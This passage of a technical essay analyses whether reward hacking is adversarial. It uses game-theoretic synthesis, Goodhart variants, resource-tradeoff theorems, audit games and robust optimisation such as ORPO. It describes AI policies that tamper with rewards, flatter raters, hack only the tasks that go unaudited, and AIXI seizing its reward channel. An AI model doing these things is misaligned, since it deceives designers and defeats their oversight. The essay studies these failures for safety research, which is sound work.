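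Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank controllers by how much they cooperate. Their motivating case is a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's and must keep the total free of jitter, on the assumption that the pilot steers reasonably. It could meet this specification by provoking the pilot into steering badly. Three of the levels they distinguish are:

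1. The controller can enforce both the assumption and the guarantee.
2. It can enforce the guarantee whenever the assumption holds, and always leaves the environment a chance to keep the assumption.
3. It can enforce neither, but the controller and the environment can achieve both together.

The patient robot is at level 2. The full ranking comes from 128 combinations of conditions, which reduce to 15 distinct ones. The synthesis program builds a controller that reaches the highest level available and moves up if the environment's behaviour allows it. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis from LTL. Majumdar and colleagues' method covers only one form of cooperation, but it has the much lower complexity of GR(1).

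### Opponents with goals of their own

All these repairs require the system to be considerate towards an environment whose goals are unspecified. A larger change is to give the other players goals of their own. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) describes two computers that share files. Each computer's goal is to download again and again, and it gains nothing by uploading. A download succeeds only if the other computer uploads at the same time, so neither can guarantee even one download against a hostile partner.

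Suppose one computer announces that it will upload in the first step and then copy whatever its partner did in the previous step. The partner can now keep downloading only if it keeps uploading. Because the partner has a goal of its own, it keeps uploading, and the first computer reaches its goal too.

In rational synthesis, the program receives one formula for the system's objective and one for each agent's. It returns a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each agent. If everyone follows these strategies, the system meets its objective, and the agents' strategies are in equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) distinguishes this cooperative version from a non-cooperative one, in which the system must succeed whichever equilibrium the agents settle on. The non-cooperative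 version is safer for a designer who can't tell a trained agent which equilibrium to play.

*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) justifies working with goals on the grounds that identifying them is often easier than modelling how a person or a sophisticated robot will behave. This suits reward hacking fairly well, because the designer has the proxy reward as a program or a trained model but does not know what policy training will produce. Using the proxy as the agent's goal still assumes that training produces a policy that maximises it.

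### A leader who knows how the follower will respond

The leader-follower games of the previous section can also take place on a graph. Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2020), in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games*, put two weights on every edge, one for each player. The leader's strategy covers the whole game. If the follower has several best responses, the cooperative value assumes that it picks the one the leader prefers, and the adversarial value assumes the worst of them:

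adversarial value = sup over leader strategies σ₀ of (inf over best responses σ₁ to σ₀ of the leader's payoff).

Here sup and inf mean the highest and lowest values that the payoff can reach or approach. In a zero-sum game, the infimum would cover all the follower's strategies, not just its best responses.

A two-vertex arena shows how much this can matter. At its own vertex, the agent can either work or tamper. Working earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, and keeps the token where it is. Tampering earns a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0.2, and sends the token to the designer's vertex. The designer can hold the token there for as long as they like before returning it, and each of their moves earns 0 under both rewards. Payoffs are long-run averages per move. The designer announces how many moves they will make after each act of tampering, including the move that returns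 the token.

| Designer's moves after tampering | Agent's proxy average from always tampering | Agent's best response | Designer's true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Tamper | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | Indifferent | Between 0.07 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Work | 1 |

With two moves, the designer gets 1 under the cooperative calculation and 0.07 under the adversarial one. With three moves, the agent has a reason to work, and the designer gets 1 without relying on a lucky choice.

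In the zero-sum model, by contrast, the designer should return the token at once and accept 0.1, because a strict opponent would always tamper and every extra move would lower the designer's average. If the designer does this with an agent that maximises the proxy, tampering becomes the agent's best response and the designer does get 0.1. The worst-case strategy therefore gives up 0.9 per move, because it removes the penalty that would have deterred the agent.

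Of these models, this one most closely resembles a designer and an agent in training. The proxy and the true reward are separate, the designer commits first, and the agent responds to its own reward, as in economists' principal-agent models. But deterrence depends on the designer noticing the tampering and on the agent having learned what happens when it tampers.

The calculations are harder than in zero-sum games. Filiot and colleagues show that with long-run averages the follower may have no exact best response, so their definition uses responses within a small margin ε of the best. The leader may need memory, and can sometimes approach the adversarial value without reaching it. Deciding whether the value exceeds a given threshold is in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. For discounted sums, the usual payoff in reinforcement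 learning, Filiot and colleagues link the threshold question for the cooperative value to the open problem of deciding whether some infinite sequence drawn from a given set of numbers has exactly a given discounted sum. They can solve versions that leave a gap around the threshold, but even these are NP-hard.

### The same loophole one level up

Brice studies rational verification in games with several followers, which asks whether a given leader strategy earns more than a threshold against every rational response. The problem is coNP-complete for parity and mean-payoff games, so a program can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time, but probably no program can decide every case that fast.

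Brice found that a leader can pass this test because the followers have no rational response. If a rational response is defined as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the followers' strategies must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, and some mean-payoff games have no such equilibrium. The statement "every rational response gives the leader more than 1" is then vacuously true. In Brice's example, the leader owns no vertex and always receives 0, yet passes.

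Brice calls this the temptation of chaos. A leader with unlimited memory can even create the problem deliberately, by rewarding a follower for delaying a certain move as long as possible, provided the follower eventually makes it. The follower then has no best response, because waiting longer would always be better. The leader thus makes the assumption of rationality impossible to satisfy, much as the delivery robot's controller made the assumption about the door false.

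To fix this, Brice requires the strategy to succeed against responses that are as close to rational as the game allows. If no exact equilibrium exists, the test uses the smallest ε for which there are strategies that nobody can improve on by more than ε. For subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games, a program can run the new test in polynomial time if it can repeatedly call an NP solver. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if a good leader strategy exists in mean-payoff games with several followers, so finding one may be impossible in general, even though checking one is not.

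### A worst-case guarantee with a good average

A designer who has a forecast of an agent's behavior may still want protection in case the forecast is wrong. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) looks for strategies that keep the payoff above a threshold against every opponent and also achieve a good average payoff against a given probabilistic model of the opponent.

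They illustrate this with a commuter who must reach work within an hour. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. A better plan is to try the train and, if it is delayed three times in a row, go home and cycle. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37.45.

With long-run averages, the combined problem is in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone, although the strategies may need a lot of memory. For shortest-path problems like the commute, the combined problem is NP-hard, though either requirement alone can be solved in polynomial time. A player may also need more memory against a strategic opponent than against chance. In *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, Dantam and Mayr (2026) study a player who wants a positive average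 payoff while meeting a parity condition. Against chance alone, the player needs no memory if it can randomise, but against an opponent it may need one memory state for every even priority.

In the tampering arena, suppose a designer wants at least 0.05 in the worst case and expects the agent to tamper in one choice out of ten. Taking three moves to return the token after each act of tampering still guarantees 0.05, but holding it forever guarantees only 0. If the forecast is right, returning the token at once averages about 0.84, compared with 0.71 for taking three moves, so the method selects returning it at once. But the forecast is fixed, so it doesn't account for how an agent still in training would respond to the penalty. This matters less for a deployed policy that no longer learns, and there a forecast based on observed behaviour makes sense.

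### When the specification itself is wrong

All of these methods take the designer's objective as given. Some protect the assumption and others predict how a follower will respond, but none of them check whether the written guarantee or the leader's weights express what the designer wants.

*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes how a simple assumption went wrong. The developers assumed that once the forklift turned, its distance sensor would read "clear". Synthesis succeeded and the controller looked right on inspection, but in a real room the forklift turned and stopped in a corner. A rule against obstructing the environment would not have helped, because the forklift hadn't obstructed anything. Later the developers added a guarantee that the forklift would pick up cargo and not drop it between stations. This made the specification unrealisable, and the assumption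 that would have fixed it was too complicated for them to write in GR(1).

A mistake in the guarantee is even harder to detect from inside the game. Suppose the delivery robot's designer writes "the robot reaches the office again and again" and forgets to mention parcels. A robot that waits for the door to open and then drives through without a parcel satisfies both the assumption and the guarantee. It gets the top cooperative payoff and is non-conflicting. If the arena's vertices don't record whether the robot is carrying a parcel, the solver can't distinguish an empty robot from a loaded one.

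## Whether the agent opposes its designer

The delivery robot that drives to the office without a parcel meets the specification, and the missing parcels don't affect its score. A zero-sum opponent would try to keep the parcels from arriving, but the robot has no reason to, so it isn't working against its designer.

One argument for modelling reward hacking as a zero-sum game overlooks this difference. It has three steps:

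1. The agent maximises the proxy reward.
2. The proxy reward differs from the true reward.
3. Therefore the agent minimises the true reward.

Step 3 doesn't follow. It would hold for every set of available policies only if the proxy ranked policies in exactly the reverse order of the true reward. If the agent has only two policies to choose between, it picks the one with the higher proxy return, and this minimises the true reward only if the other policy is at least as good for the designer. The same would have to be true of every pair.

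With a fixed set of policies, the policy with the highest proxy reward can happen to be the worst one for the designer. This was the case in the small arena once "destroy" had a proxy reward of 4, but it was a coincidence of the numbers. With the original numbers, the policies rank from best to worst as tampering, working, destroying by proxy reward, and as working, tampering, destroying by true reward. The two rankings differ on one of the three pairs of policies.

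Exact reversal is a very special case. Returns are linear in the visit counts, so a proxy and a true reward rank all policies, including randomised ones, in opposite orders only if

J_proxy(π) = c − k · J_true(π) for every policy π,

where c is a constant and k is positive. For each reward function, some direction of change in the visit counts raises the return fastest, and an arrow can represent that direction. If the two arrows point the same way, no hack is possible. If they point in exactly opposite ways, the game is zero-sum. At any angle in between, an agent that still mixes its actions can change its policy in some ways that raise one return and lower the other, and in other ways that raise both.

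An agent opposes its designer if it prefers an outcome because the outcome is bad for the designer. It is indifferent if the true reward doesn't affect its choice. One way to tell the two apart is to change the true reward and leave the proxy alone. If the true reward for tampering were −50 per step, a proxy maximiser would tamper just as before, and it would do the same if the reward were 5. A strict opponent's choice would depend on the true reward, and at −50 it would switch from destroying to tampering.

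### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In each, a regulator has a goal G but selects or acts on a metric M.

- **Regressional:** M equals G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for a lot of noise. An example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
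- **Extremal:** selection pushes M into a range where its relationship to G is different. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between M and G. A teacher who alters the grades raises the scores without improving anyone's learning.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals different from the regulator's, breaks the link. In the standard (possibly invented) story, the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

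Only the adversarial mechanism needs a second agent, and even that agent's goals differ from the regulator's without directly opposing them. The cobra breeders wanted the bounty and had no particular wish for more cobras in the streets. They would presumably have caught wild cobras if that had been easier.

The copying of code in CodeWorld resembles the cobra story. In Manheim and Garrabrant's description, the regulator uses an incentive to tie the agent's goal to the metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked. The overlooked cause was breeding cobras in the cobra story, and in CodeWorld it was copying a finished implementation from a folder of build files.

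Under the regressional mechanism, a proxy's failure can be mild. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the expected value of G is half of M. A policy that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, while one that scores 2 is worth 1, so selecting harder on the proxy still helps.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too much is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

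An invented example shows how rare, large errors can do harm. Suppose the true rewards of policies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a scoring bug adds 10 to the proxy reward of one policy in a thousand, at random. A designer who tries 10 policies and keeps the top scorer gets a true reward of about 1.5 on average. Trying 100 policies raises this to about 2.3, but trying 1,000 lowers it to about 1.4. With 1,000 policies, the top scorer is usually one whose score the bug raised, and such policies are on average no better than the others.

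An opponent choosing from the same 1,000 policies would pick the one with the lowest true reward, about −3.2. So strong selection on a faulty proxy can make things worse for the designer and still leave them far better off than an opponent would.

### Shared resources

An indifferent agent can do as much damage as an opponent when everything the designer values draws on the same limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for a human who gives a robot an incomplete objective. They make these assumptions:

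- The state of the world consists of L numbers, called attributes, and each has a lower limit.
- The human's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute therefore uses up some of a common budget.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them.
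- The robot improves the proxy step by step until it reaches, or gets as close as it likes to, the highest feasible value.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lower limit. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these attributes a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

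Suppose a household robot has 10 hours and spends x of them tidying and the other y checking for hazards. The true utility is √x + √y, and the proxy is x.

| Tidying (x) | Checking (y) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The robot ends up doing no checks, as an opponent would. But an opponent would also stop tidying, and the true utility would be 0. The robot is maximising a proxy, and it cuts the checks only because it needs the hours for tidying.

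Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state isn't always worse than the initial one. If the robot had started with no tidying and nine hours of checks, the true utility would have risen from 3 to 3.16. Their main theorem gives the conditions for a guaranteed loss of any size. The set of feasible states that reach any given level of utility must be compact, which loosely means that going too far in any direction makes the state either impossible or bad. At least one attribute outside the proxy must also have a low enough lower limit. Hours can't go below zero, so the damage in the example is small, but a neglected attribute such as a household's savings could fall much further.

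Some of these assumptions don't fit reward hacking very well. The agent gains nothing by cutting a quality that uses no resources or that comes automatically with a measured one. The assumption of complete optimisation also matters, since a robot that stopped at five hours of each would have been ideal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose proxy covers advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but leaves out diversity and the community's well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

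Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also compare an adversarial robot with an indifferent one. Both robots raise the proxy, and the human can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. The adversarial robot raises an attribute mentioned in the proxy by a tiny amount and cuts an unmentioned one by a huge amount. The best gain the human can guarantee against it is 0, by switching it off immediately. They call this result unsatisfying and then consider an "efficient" robot, which cuts an attribute only to free resources for raising the proxy.

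With the efficient robot, the human can guarantee an improvement, at least for a while, by choosing a proxy that includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from spending a little more of the budget on it. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/(2√x) for tidying and 1/(2√y) for checks. They start at 0.5 and 0.17, so a proxy that includes only tidying is a good choice. They become equal at five hours each, and the human then has to stop the robot or change the proxy. This works only if the robot is slow enough for the human to intervene in time and the human knows what another hour of each task is worth.

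A designer who assumes the robot is an opponent would switch it off, while one who assumes it is an indifferent optimiser would run it and keep revising the proxy. If the robot is in fact indifferent, switching it off gives up all the gains from running it and revising the proxy.

### Qualities that nobody measures

A similar result concerns effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any optimised agent will neglect the qualities its evaluators don't check. They start from five axioms:

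1. The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent's total effort is finite.
5. With several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools, because tools can interact well or badly.

The model gives each quality i a weight wᵢ for its value to the designer and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight rᵢ. The agent acts as if it had weights of its own:

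- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's goals. Wang and Huang define the distortion index Dᵢ as the agent's weight on quality i divided by the designer's. The index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one.

For example, a coding agent might divide 10 units of effort between passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and readability, which it doesn't. The designer values both equally, the reward weight for tests is 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality is the square root of the effort put into it. The indices are 1 for tests and 0.5 for readability. The agent puts 8 units into tests and 2 into readability, which gives the designer a total value of 4.24. An even split would give 4.47.

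An opponent would put in no effort, leaving the total value at 0 however much effort it had available. If the agent's effort doubles to 20 units, the agent spends 16 on tests and 4 on readability, and the total value rises to 6. A more capable agent is therefore better for the designer in this example.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent always puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose. They acknowledge that this is a case of a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers who shift effort to whatever their employer can measure. The "equilibrium" in their title is the agent's best division of effort under a fixed evaluation. The designer makes no move in response, so this is a one-player problem like ordinary training.

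Most of the axioms are hard to dispute, but the second relies on the number of dimensions in the score, which is the wrong test. Wang and Huang say that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however elaborate the model that produces it. Yet a single score equal to w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where the q's are the qualities and the w's are the right weights, would lead the agent to do exactly what the designer wants. The score needs to respond to every quality in the right proportion. Real scores rarely do, so the conclusion may often be true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the score having only one dimension.

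The proof also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Wang and Huang accept that effort spent on measured qualities can also benefit unmeasured ones, and they expect this to reduce the neglect but not eliminate it.

Wang and Huang offer the distortion index as a check that designers can make before deployment. Designers would estimate wᵢ from experts or users and take rᵢ from the reward model. If human raters can't easily tell a pleasing answer from a correct one, the index for pleasing users will be higher than the index for accuracy, which predicts flattery. This use of the index is sensible, but Wang and Huang also claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, which is wrong. If the reward weight for tests in the example falls to 0.8, the index for tests falls to 0.9, but the agent still spends about 7.6 units on them, far more than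 the ideal 5. Total effort is fixed, so an index is informative only when compared with the others.

The fifth axiom is meant to show that agents with many tools hack more. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check only a fixed number of dimensions per tool will cover a shrinking share of them as tools are added. Wang and Huang conclude from this that the distortion keeps growing, but their own model doesn't support the inference. If all qualities matter equally and the other settings stay as in the example, the designer loses 5.7% of the best possible value when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and nothing when it covers none. When little is measured, the agent mostly trades the neglected qualities off against each other, and it weighs them in the right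 proportions. The loss could still grow if the reward for the few measured qualities became very large.

### Detection, where interests do conflict

Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that an agent above some level of capability may gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing better work. That situation would be much closer to a contest between the agent and its designer, because the designer would want the evaluation to work and the agent would gain if it failed.

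An inspection game illustrates the extent of this conflict. The agent chooses between honest work and a hack, and the designer chooses whether to audit. In this invented example, the agent's payoff is 1 for honest work, 3 for a hack without an audit, and −2 for a hack with an audit. An audit lowers the designer's payoff by 0.2, and catching a hack raises it.

| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Agent 1, designer 1 | Agent 1, designer 0.8 |
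| Hack | Agent 3, designer 0 | Agent −2, designer 0.6 |

Once the agent hacks, an audit lowers its payoff by 5 and raises the designer's by 0.6, so their interests are opposed over whether an audit happens. They are not opposed across the whole game, because both get a higher payoff from honest work without an audit than from a hack with one.

If the designer audits with probability p, a hack earns the agent 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p on average. Honest work earns 1, so the agent is indifferent at p = 0.4, prefers to hack at lower audit rates, and prefers to work honestly at higher ones.

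If both choose at the same time, neither can settle on a fixed choice. The agent would hack if the designer never audited, but if the designer always audited, the agent would be honest and the audits would waste money. In the equilibrium, the designer audits 40% of the time, the agent hacks 25% of the time, and the designer gets 0.75. If the designer can announce an audit rate just above 40% and keep to it, the agent works and the designer gets about 0.92.

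In a zero-sum version, the agent would always hack, because hacking lowers the designer's payoff whether or not the designer audits. The designer would therefore always audit, which guarantees a payoff of 0.6. If the designer always audited the agent in the table, that agent would work honestly and the designer would get 0.8. This policy is safe, but the payoff is 0.12 lower than it needs to be.

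The calculation assumes an agent that weighs penalties. During training, the optimiser can have the same effect on a policy that doesn't weigh them. At an audit rate of 0.3, hacks earn 1.5 on average and training makes them more common, while at 0.5 they earn 0.5 and become rarer. But training can only make a hack rarer this way if the policy tries it during training. An audit after training can catch a hack, but it won't deter a policy that has stopped learning and takes no account of penalties.

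The policy also must not be able to tell which tasks are audited. If it can, it can work honestly on those and hack the rest. At an audit rate of 0.4, this earns 2.2 on average, and it beats honest work at any rate below 1. Penalising caught hacks then rewards the policy for learning to avoid detection.

### The dispute over adversarial framing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI safety needs a "security mindset" like that of computer security. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), one character wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it. The other objects that a computer able to decrypt the file must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker could steal the key too. The dialogue presents defending against errors in one's own assumptions as the deeper habit, and external enemies as a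 secondary concern.

This position doesn't require an agent that opposes its designer. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* says that the AI safety and computer security mindsets aren't identical, since an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right. It claims that strong optimisation still causes many of the same failures as an adversary would. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the signal on its reward channel. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would train it by controlling the signal. Nick Hay, then Hutter's student, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. This would bring it into conflict with the programmers even though it has no hostility towards them.

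A companion page, Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, goes further and advises designers never to run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. Barriers against the AI should be a fallback, like the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they don't intend the plant to melt down. On this view, a designer who has to win a zero-sum game against an agent has already made a serious mistake. The game can still be useful for designing the fallback barriers.

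Pope objects to the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. Pope argues that a technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time stays about that reliable, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, doesn't adapt to defeat it. A reply to a critic in the comments makes a similar point, that the laws governing training aren't "thinking back". Pope accepts that users attack deployed models and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary.

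Pope is right that gradient descent doesn't plot against anyone, but the argument is weaker for the policy that training produces. Suppose a filter removes the reward from 99 out of 100 hacks and the remaining one still earns more reward than honest work. If the policy ever produces that hack, further training will make it more common. The policy will then have adapted to the filter, even though the training algorithm hasn't changed, and the filter's success rate will fall much as it would against human attackers.

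Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for such thinking, two of which are easy to confuse. The first is that somebody may be optimising against you, in which case removing some of their options achieves little. The second is that most of the available options may be bad, in which case it matters how common the bad ones are. Shlegeris puts a misaligned AI in the first category and gradient descent in the second. If half of the policies that training might find are safe, there is an even chance of getting a safe one.

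Reward hacking falls somewhere between choosing the policy that harms the designer most and choosing one at random. Training favours policies that score well on the proxy, so a rare loophole can matter a great deal if it scores higher than the intended behaviour and the policy can reach it. Removing 90% of loopholes may therefore solve the problem or have almost no effect, depending on which ones are left.

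Another of Shlegeris's reasons applies even if nobody is hostile. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. The engineers of the level crossing treat the trains as an enemy for much the same reason.

Gleave and colleagues are more willing to use the word "adversary". In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they consider training a main system with the help of another, such as a learned reward. They argue that if the helper supplies the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of the main system's objective. The adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent. They rate the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but only low to medium for imitation learning, where the system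 gains little by fooling anything. An adversary, as they use the word, needs an incentive and some ability, but doesn't have to be hostile. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* similarly argues that there is a more fundamental kind of adversity than someone wanting to hurt you.

Pope thus disagrees with Gleave and colleagues less about how training works than about what counts as an adversary. A critic in the comments on Arbital's page draws a more useful distinction between two kinds of failure. In the first, a designer optimises for X and is unhappy with the result because X was the wrong target. In the second, a designer optimises for X and gets a system that pursues another goal, Y. Reward hacking in training is mostly the first kind. The second kind could produce a system that deliberately pretends to pursue X, and the security comparison fits that case much better.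 The reply on the same page is that even the first kind pits the designer's ability to foresee strange solutions against the AI's ability to find them.

There is also a case for dropping the word "hacking". Each update made rewarded behaviour more likely, and the agent found behaviour that scores well on the reward function it was trained on. If the designer dislikes the result, the fault lies in the objective, since the agent has not broken into anything or taken a side. This fits well with the formal definition, under which hackability is a property of two reward functions.

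But correcting the objective may not be enough once a policy has learned to look for shortcuts. The models that Gui tested searched for leaked answers even where there were none. A designer can also know what they want and still write a faulty objective. The CodeWorld developers could have said at any time that copying a finished solution was unacceptable, but the tests they used as a reward couldn't detect copying.

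## Planning against the worst reward the evidence allows

A designer who doesn't know the true reward can plan for the worst without believing that the agent is an enemy. As in the earlier game against a chooser of the true reward, an imaginary opponent picks from the collection 𝓡 of reward functions that the evidence leaves open. The designer solves

max over policies π of (min over reward functions R in 𝓡 of J(π, R)).

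The solution is the max-min policy, which earns at least the value of this problem if the true reward is in 𝓡. The policy has no guarantee for rewards outside 𝓡.

### One choice of reward, or one for every move

The return is a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts, so each side makes a single choice. The agent chooses a table of visit counts (its occupancy measure), and the opponent chooses a table of rewards.

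Suppose there are two actions and the evidence leaves two reward functions open.

| | Reward under R₁ | Reward under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 2 | 0 |
| Action b | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always takes the same action guarantees itself a reward of only 0. If it takes action a for a fraction p of the time, it earns 2p under R₁ and 1 − p under R₂. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, and the agent then earns 2/3 under either function.

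If the opponent had to announce the reward first and could name only R₁ or R₂, the agent would gain, since it would get 2 or 1. But an opponent who could also name averages of the two would give R₁ a weight of 1/3 and R₂ a weight of 2/3. Both actions would then pay 2/3, and the agent could get no more than that. Because the payoff is linear in both tables, the order of play makes no difference whenever 𝓡 is closed and bounded and contains every average of its members.

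If the players alternate, as in a graph game, the agent takes an action, and the opponent sees it before picking the reward function for that round. The opponent answers a with R₂ and b with R₁, so the agent gets 0 every round, and the guarantee falls from 2/3 to 0.

The drop comes from letting the reward depend on what the agent has just done. Even if the opponent picks a new function every round, an agent that randomises still averages 2/3 as long as the opponent can't see or predict its action. If the reward stays fixed, the agent can average 2/3 without randomising, by repeating a, b, b forever.

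A fixed reward fits reward hacking much better than one an opponent can change after each action. What the designer wants may be unclear, but it doesn't change in response to what the agent does. In CodeWorld, copying code is as unwelcome on the hundredth task as on the first. A turn-based game would still give a valid guarantee, but it would be lower than necessary.

Researchers who study robust decision processes, in which the designer is unsure of the rewards or transition probabilities, call an uncertainty set rectangular if the opponent can choose the value for each pair of state and action independently of the others. In the example, a rectangular set would let the opponent choose 0 or 2 for a and, separately, 0 or 1 for b. The set would therefore include a function that assigns 0 to both, which the evidence had ruled out, and the guarantee would again be 0.

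Liu and colleagues recount that early work on these problems relied on rectangular sets because they allow efficient algorithms, although the resulting policies are overcautious. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, a rectangular set makes the problem close to a graph game. The agent acts, the opponent picks the probabilities of the next state, the next state is drawn at random from them, and play continues. When only the rewards are uncertain, the opponent facing a rectangular set picks the lowest possible reward for every state-action pair, whatever the policy, so the agent faces an ordinary one-player problem with those rewards.

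### Correlation as evidence

The guarantee is useful only if 𝓡 contains the true reward but not every other reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a collection based on how designers choose proxies. They argue that a designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In one of their simulators, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the goal is short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The trained cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

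A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward, for some r > 0, if the two have a correlation coefficient of r over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Each pair is weighted by how often the policy visits it. If r = 1, the proxy is an increasing linear function of the true reward on those pairs.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose this definition after rejecting two others. Requiring a proxy to be unhackable, as Skalse and colleagues define it, would exclude nearly every proxy in use. Requiring it to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere would exclude the traffic proxy, which is far from the true reward when a ramp is blocked. The chosen definition does exclude the negative of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy, even though training on it would also lower the true reward.

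The definition puts no condition on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, and hardly any on pairs it visits rarely. People almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation in ordinary traffic provides almost no information about that behaviour. In all five test environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but after training on the proxy alone, the true reward fell below the reference policy's.

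Their remedy is occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, or ORPO, which penalises a policy for visiting different pairs from the reference policy. Let L(s, a) be the new policy's visits to a pair divided by the reference policy's visits to it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits, so it is 0 if the two policies visit everything equally often. ORPO maximises

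J_proxy(π) − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the reference policy's visits. Here visit counts are shares that add up to 1, and J is the average reward on those visits. A weaker correlation means a heavier penalty.

The usual penalty in training language models from human feedback uses the KL divergence to compare the two policies' actions in each state. ORPO differs in two ways. First, it compares the states the policies reach. In a simulator of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly too little insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Second, ORPO uses χ², which gives a much larger penalty for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the new policy visits a pair 100 times as often as the reference policy, the KL penalty is about 4.6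 per visit and the χ² penalty is about 100.

In the insulin simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −73 thousand. Training on the proxy with no penalty gave −599 thousand, and penalising differences in actions gave about −73 to −75 thousand, no better than the reference policy. ORPO reached −48 thousand, close to the −43 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. In a pandemic simulator, ORPO improved the true reward only from −12.3 to −11.2, while training on the true reward gave −2.7. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer can't identify without measuring the true reward.

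### Finding the worst correlated reward

ORPO relies on a lower bound on the true reward, but the evidence supports a higher one. Liu and colleagues derive the exact worst case over all r-correlated reward functions.

1. Rescale the proxy and every candidate for the true reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference policy's visits. This changes the units of the guarantee but not the choice of policy.
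2. Write the new policy's return as an average over the reference policy's visits in which each pair counts L(s, a) times. The payoff and the evidence then refer to the same visits.
3. Split each candidate into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part is the same for all candidates. It contributes r·E, where E is the new policy's average rescaled proxy reward.
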